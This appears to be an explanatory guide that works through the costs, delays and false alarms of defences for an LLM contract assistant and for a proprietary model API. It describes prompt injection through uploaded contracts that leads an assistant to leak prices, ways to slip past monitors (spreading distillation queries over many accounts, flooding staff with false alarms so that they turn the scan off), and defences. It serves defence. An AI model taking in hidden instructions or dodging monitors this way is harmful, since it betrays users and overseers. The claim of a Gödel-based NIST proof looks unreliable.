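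Confirming all 2,000 such emails a day, at $2 of a lawyer's time each, would cost $1 million over 250 working days. The remaining 19 hijackings would cost $1.9 million, so the prompts would save money only if lawyers stopped more than half of them. In Anthropic's study, testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the company asks only about the 400 emails a day that contain an attachment or a long passage from a contract, the cost falls to $200,000, which stopping two hijackings a year would cover. A hijacked assistant could still leak a price by paraphrasing it in a short message.

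### Adding up the design

| Control | Placement | Delay to first token (ms) | Computing per day | Users wrongly interrupted per day | Reviewer hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and spending limits | Before the model | 3 | $5 | 20 | 1 |
| Permission filter in the search | Before the model | 25 | $10 | 10 | 1 |
| Document scan | At upload | 0 | $73 | 150 | 2 |
| Guard that scores questions but blocks nothing | Alongside the model | 0 | $48 | 0 | 0 |
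| Limits on attachments and recipients | After the response, before sending | 0 | Under $1 | 0, plus 400 confirmations | 0 |
| Review of suspicious accounts | After the response, from logs | 0 | Under $1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random string that separates tenants' cached text | In the design | 0 | $70 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal-sized packets | In the design | 0 | $2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 28 | About $208 | 185 | 9 |

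These figures are all invented, though the 25 ms for the permission filter is based on the roughly 19 ms that Arceo and Narsing measured, plus an allowance for slow requests. The design also includes two rules that add negligible overhead. The company doesn't train models on tenants' contracts, and it attaches a safety identifier to every request.

Sending the answer in batches of 20 tokens would hide more from someone watching the network, but the added 400 ms delay would be enough to push the service over its 800 ms limit.

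In five hours, the reviewers can check 60 accounts at five minutes each. The company therefore ranks accounts by suspicion and reviews the top 60, because a score threshold set in advance could produce more alarms than the reviewers can handle. Because the contracts are confidential, reviewers start with scores, timing and request counts, and ask the tenant's administrator before opening any text.

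Over 250 working days, computing costs about $52,000, reviewers at $60 an hour cost $135,000, confirmations cost $200,000, and wrongful interruptions at $5 each cost $231,000. A team that compared controls only by their computing bills would miss more than 90% of the total.

### If the company owns a valuable model

A second invented company trained its own contract-review model and sells access to it through an API. It also handles a million requests a day from 500 customers, but it stores no documents and sends no emails. If someone made a good copy of the model, the company would lose $50 million in sales. A 20% chance of this each year gives an expected loss of $10 million a year, and a 5% chance that someone steals the weights adds $2.5 million.

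The company no longer needs the permission filter or email rules because there is nothing for them to protect. It returns only text and withholds word probabilities and the model's full reasoning. If customers need to know how certain a classification is, the company gives them one of three confidence levels, which gives someone trying to copy the model much less information than an exact probability would.

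Reviewers spend most of their time checking for copying. Comparing the day's traffic with past traffic in windows of 1,500 queries would again produce about two false alarms a day. If each takes two hours to investigate, they would use four of the reviewers' ten hours a day. Customers with unusual specialisms could raise this to 20 alarms and 40 hours of work a day, so the company would also have to compare each customer's traffic with that customer's own past traffic.

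A copying campaign can be small. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that used 100,000 queries. Spread over 90 days, that would be about 1,100 a day. If the queries all came from one account, the first window would fill on the second day, when the copier had about 2% of its data. If they came from 100 accounts, each would need 135 days to fill a window, so the campaign would end before any window filled. The company therefore has to link accounts by payment details, timing and shared templates. With only 500 customers, it can also verify every business before granting access, which would be much harder with 40,000 individual users.

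A company that hosts the model is also responsible for its cache. Chu and colleagues found that isolating every user's cache slowed the slowest requests by 8% to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter model. The same slowdown here would add 59 to 289 ms to a P95 of 740 ms, and even 59 ms exceeds the 50 ms limit. Starting the isolation where the customer's private text begins should add much less latency. The company can also add a probe on the model's activations.

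RAND recommends controlling all access to the weights through a software interface to prevent illegitimate copying. For models in external products, it also lists the much more expensive option of replacing the deployed model with a less capable one. Doing this for every customer would give up the sales the company wants to protect. Offering the less capable model only to customers the company has not yet verified would lose less revenue.

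### Introducing a control safely

The figures for the document scan are guesses until the company tries it on real documents. The company can first run the scan without acting on its verdicts, which is often called shadow mode. Two working weeks would cover 500,000 documents. If the scan flags 0.3% of them, reviewers will have 1,500 cases to sample from, and reading 100 takes about eight hours. The scan has to run on separate machines during this trial, or it could slow the real service even though nobody is acting on its verdicts.

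Shadow mode can't show how people react to a block. Some lawyers will restore the passage, others will upload the contract again, and a few may stop using the assistant. The company should next enforce the verdicts for about 1% of traffic. It should choose whole tenants instead of random requests, so that colleagues get consistent treatment and repeated false alarms show up. The test group is 20 tenants with about 400 users in total. Another 20 tenants with similar work form a comparison group, where the scan runs but its verdicts aren't enforced.

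Each group sends 10,000 requests a day, which is enough to measure delay. If the share of requests slower than the old P95 rises from 5% to 6% in the test group, the difference is about three standard errors after one day. Slowdowns that affect a whole tenant at once would make that result less certain. Wrongful interruptions take longer to measure. The company expects about 15 in ten working days, so 30 would be a clear warning.

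A group of 1% of tenants is far too small to measure what share of attacks the scan catches. If there are 100 hijackings a year across all tenants, the group will suffer about one. So the company has to plant its own test contracts with harmless hidden instructions. If the scan catches 81 of 100 test contracts, its true recall on that kind of attack is probably between 72% and 88%.

Complaints are useful, but many users never complain. Abandoned sessions and repeated uploads can reveal their frustration. Before the release, the company should decide which results would stop it, such as a P95 above 800 ms for 15 minutes. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on a control will find reasons to continue. If the results stay within the limits, the company can extend the control to 10% of tenants, then half, then all.

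A comparison group would be unacceptable for the permission filter because it would leave some tenants unprotected. When the company replaces an old filter, it can run both filters and return only the documents that both allow. It can then find mistakes by checking where the filters disagree, without exposing any tenant's contracts.

Staff on duty need to be able to turn a control off within a minute, without releasing new software, and should practise doing so. An attacker might trigger a flood of false alarms so that staff turn the scan off. While the scan is off, the service should therefore automatically require confirmation for every email to a new address.

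The tests have to continue after full release. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. For the contract assistant, that could mean planting new test contracts every month, including some written by people who know how the scan works.

### When a check fails

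When a check crashes or takes too long, a service that "fails open" lets the request through, and one that "fails closed" blocks it. The choice depends on what an unchecked request could do.

Suppose a guard on questions fails for ten minutes, and about 7,000 requests arrive in that time. Refusing them all would waste $35,000 of lawyers' time, at $5 per request. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, letting them all through would probably admit one attack or none. The assistant would hold only about three emails that need confirmation in the same ten minutes, so failing closed for emails would cost almost nothing. These figures assume the failure is accidental. If an attacker caused it, attacks may make up a much larger share of the traffic.

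Many checks have a third option, which is to keep the service running with fewer features:

| Failed check | Response |
|---|---|
| Permission filter | Stop searching the archive and answer only from the contract the lawyer has just uploaded |
| Document scan | Accept the document, but prevent sending in any task that uses it until the scan is complete |
| Recipient check | Hold the email |
| Request and spending counters | Give each server a fixed share of every limit |
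| Guard that scores questions | Answer, and score the questions later from the log |

Interruptions caused by outages should count toward the limit on wrongful interruptions. A permission filter that works 99.9% of the time fails on an average of about 1,000 requests a day. If every failure produced an error message, outages alone could interrupt five times as many users as the company allows. If 70% of questions concern only the uploaded contract, still answering those during an outage would reduce the errors to about 300 a day, which is still too many. A second permission server would solve this if the two rarely fail together.

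### Comparison with official and industry guidance

The design is closest to OWASP's advice, which is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences against injected instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its outputs can go. Citadelo adds that tools should run with the permissions of the person asking, that people should approve high-impact actions, and that cost controls should count tokens as well as requests. OWASP also judges a leak by what the recipient could learn from it, so a paraphrased price would count as a leak, but the contract assistant's check for long copied passages would miss it.

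The OWASP list also covers risks that the worked example leaves out, including compromised suppliers, ranked fourth, and poisoned training data, ranked fifth. A tampered software package could expose the contract assistant's keys even if its owner did everything above.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. One defence, reproduced in PromptRiskDB, restricts the tools that agents can use when handling untrusted data, much like the rule against sending after a suspicious upload. Another limits the number of queries, which makes it harder to refine attacks, run up costs or train a copy of the model.

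NIST is still preparing its guidance on these systems. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition of their taxonomy on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence". Two of the five uses the project plans to cover, language-model assistants and single agents, fit the contract assistant. The project has released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no finished controls for either of those uses.

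The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI applies mainly to the second company. CyberInsider reports that the advisory's warning signs include round-the-clock automated activity and accounts shared across several network addresses. The company could add both to its account review. The agencies also recommend silently changing the answers given to suspected distillers, which could mean shallower reasoning or a weaker model. SecureWorld notes that the agencies would make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, who should know about any change.

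The second company should not adopt silent changes based on its traffic comparison alone. With two false alarms a day, each covering a window of 1,500 queries, honest customers would unknowingly receive 3,000 worse answers a day. Openly switching suspicious accounts to a weaker model while an investigator checks them warns distillers, but it also lets honest customers object.

The agencies' three immediate actions don't specify an acceptable false-positive rate. Citadelo's checklist recommends hard spending caps but doesn't explain how to set them. The ATLAS entry on limiting queries, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, lists the attacks that the measure hinders but not its effect on legitimate users. Some of these gaps are unavoidable, because the right limit depends on a company's traffic.

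RAND explains which threats each of its controls addresses and why, but gives no figures for the delay, computing load or false alarms they cause. One control for external products is "strict input validation" to filter out harmful or sensitive inputs. The guard that the contract assistant's owner rejected would meet this requirement, but it would also interrupt about 4,700 honest users a day. A company using such a list should set its own limits on delay and false alarms for each control before it starts building.
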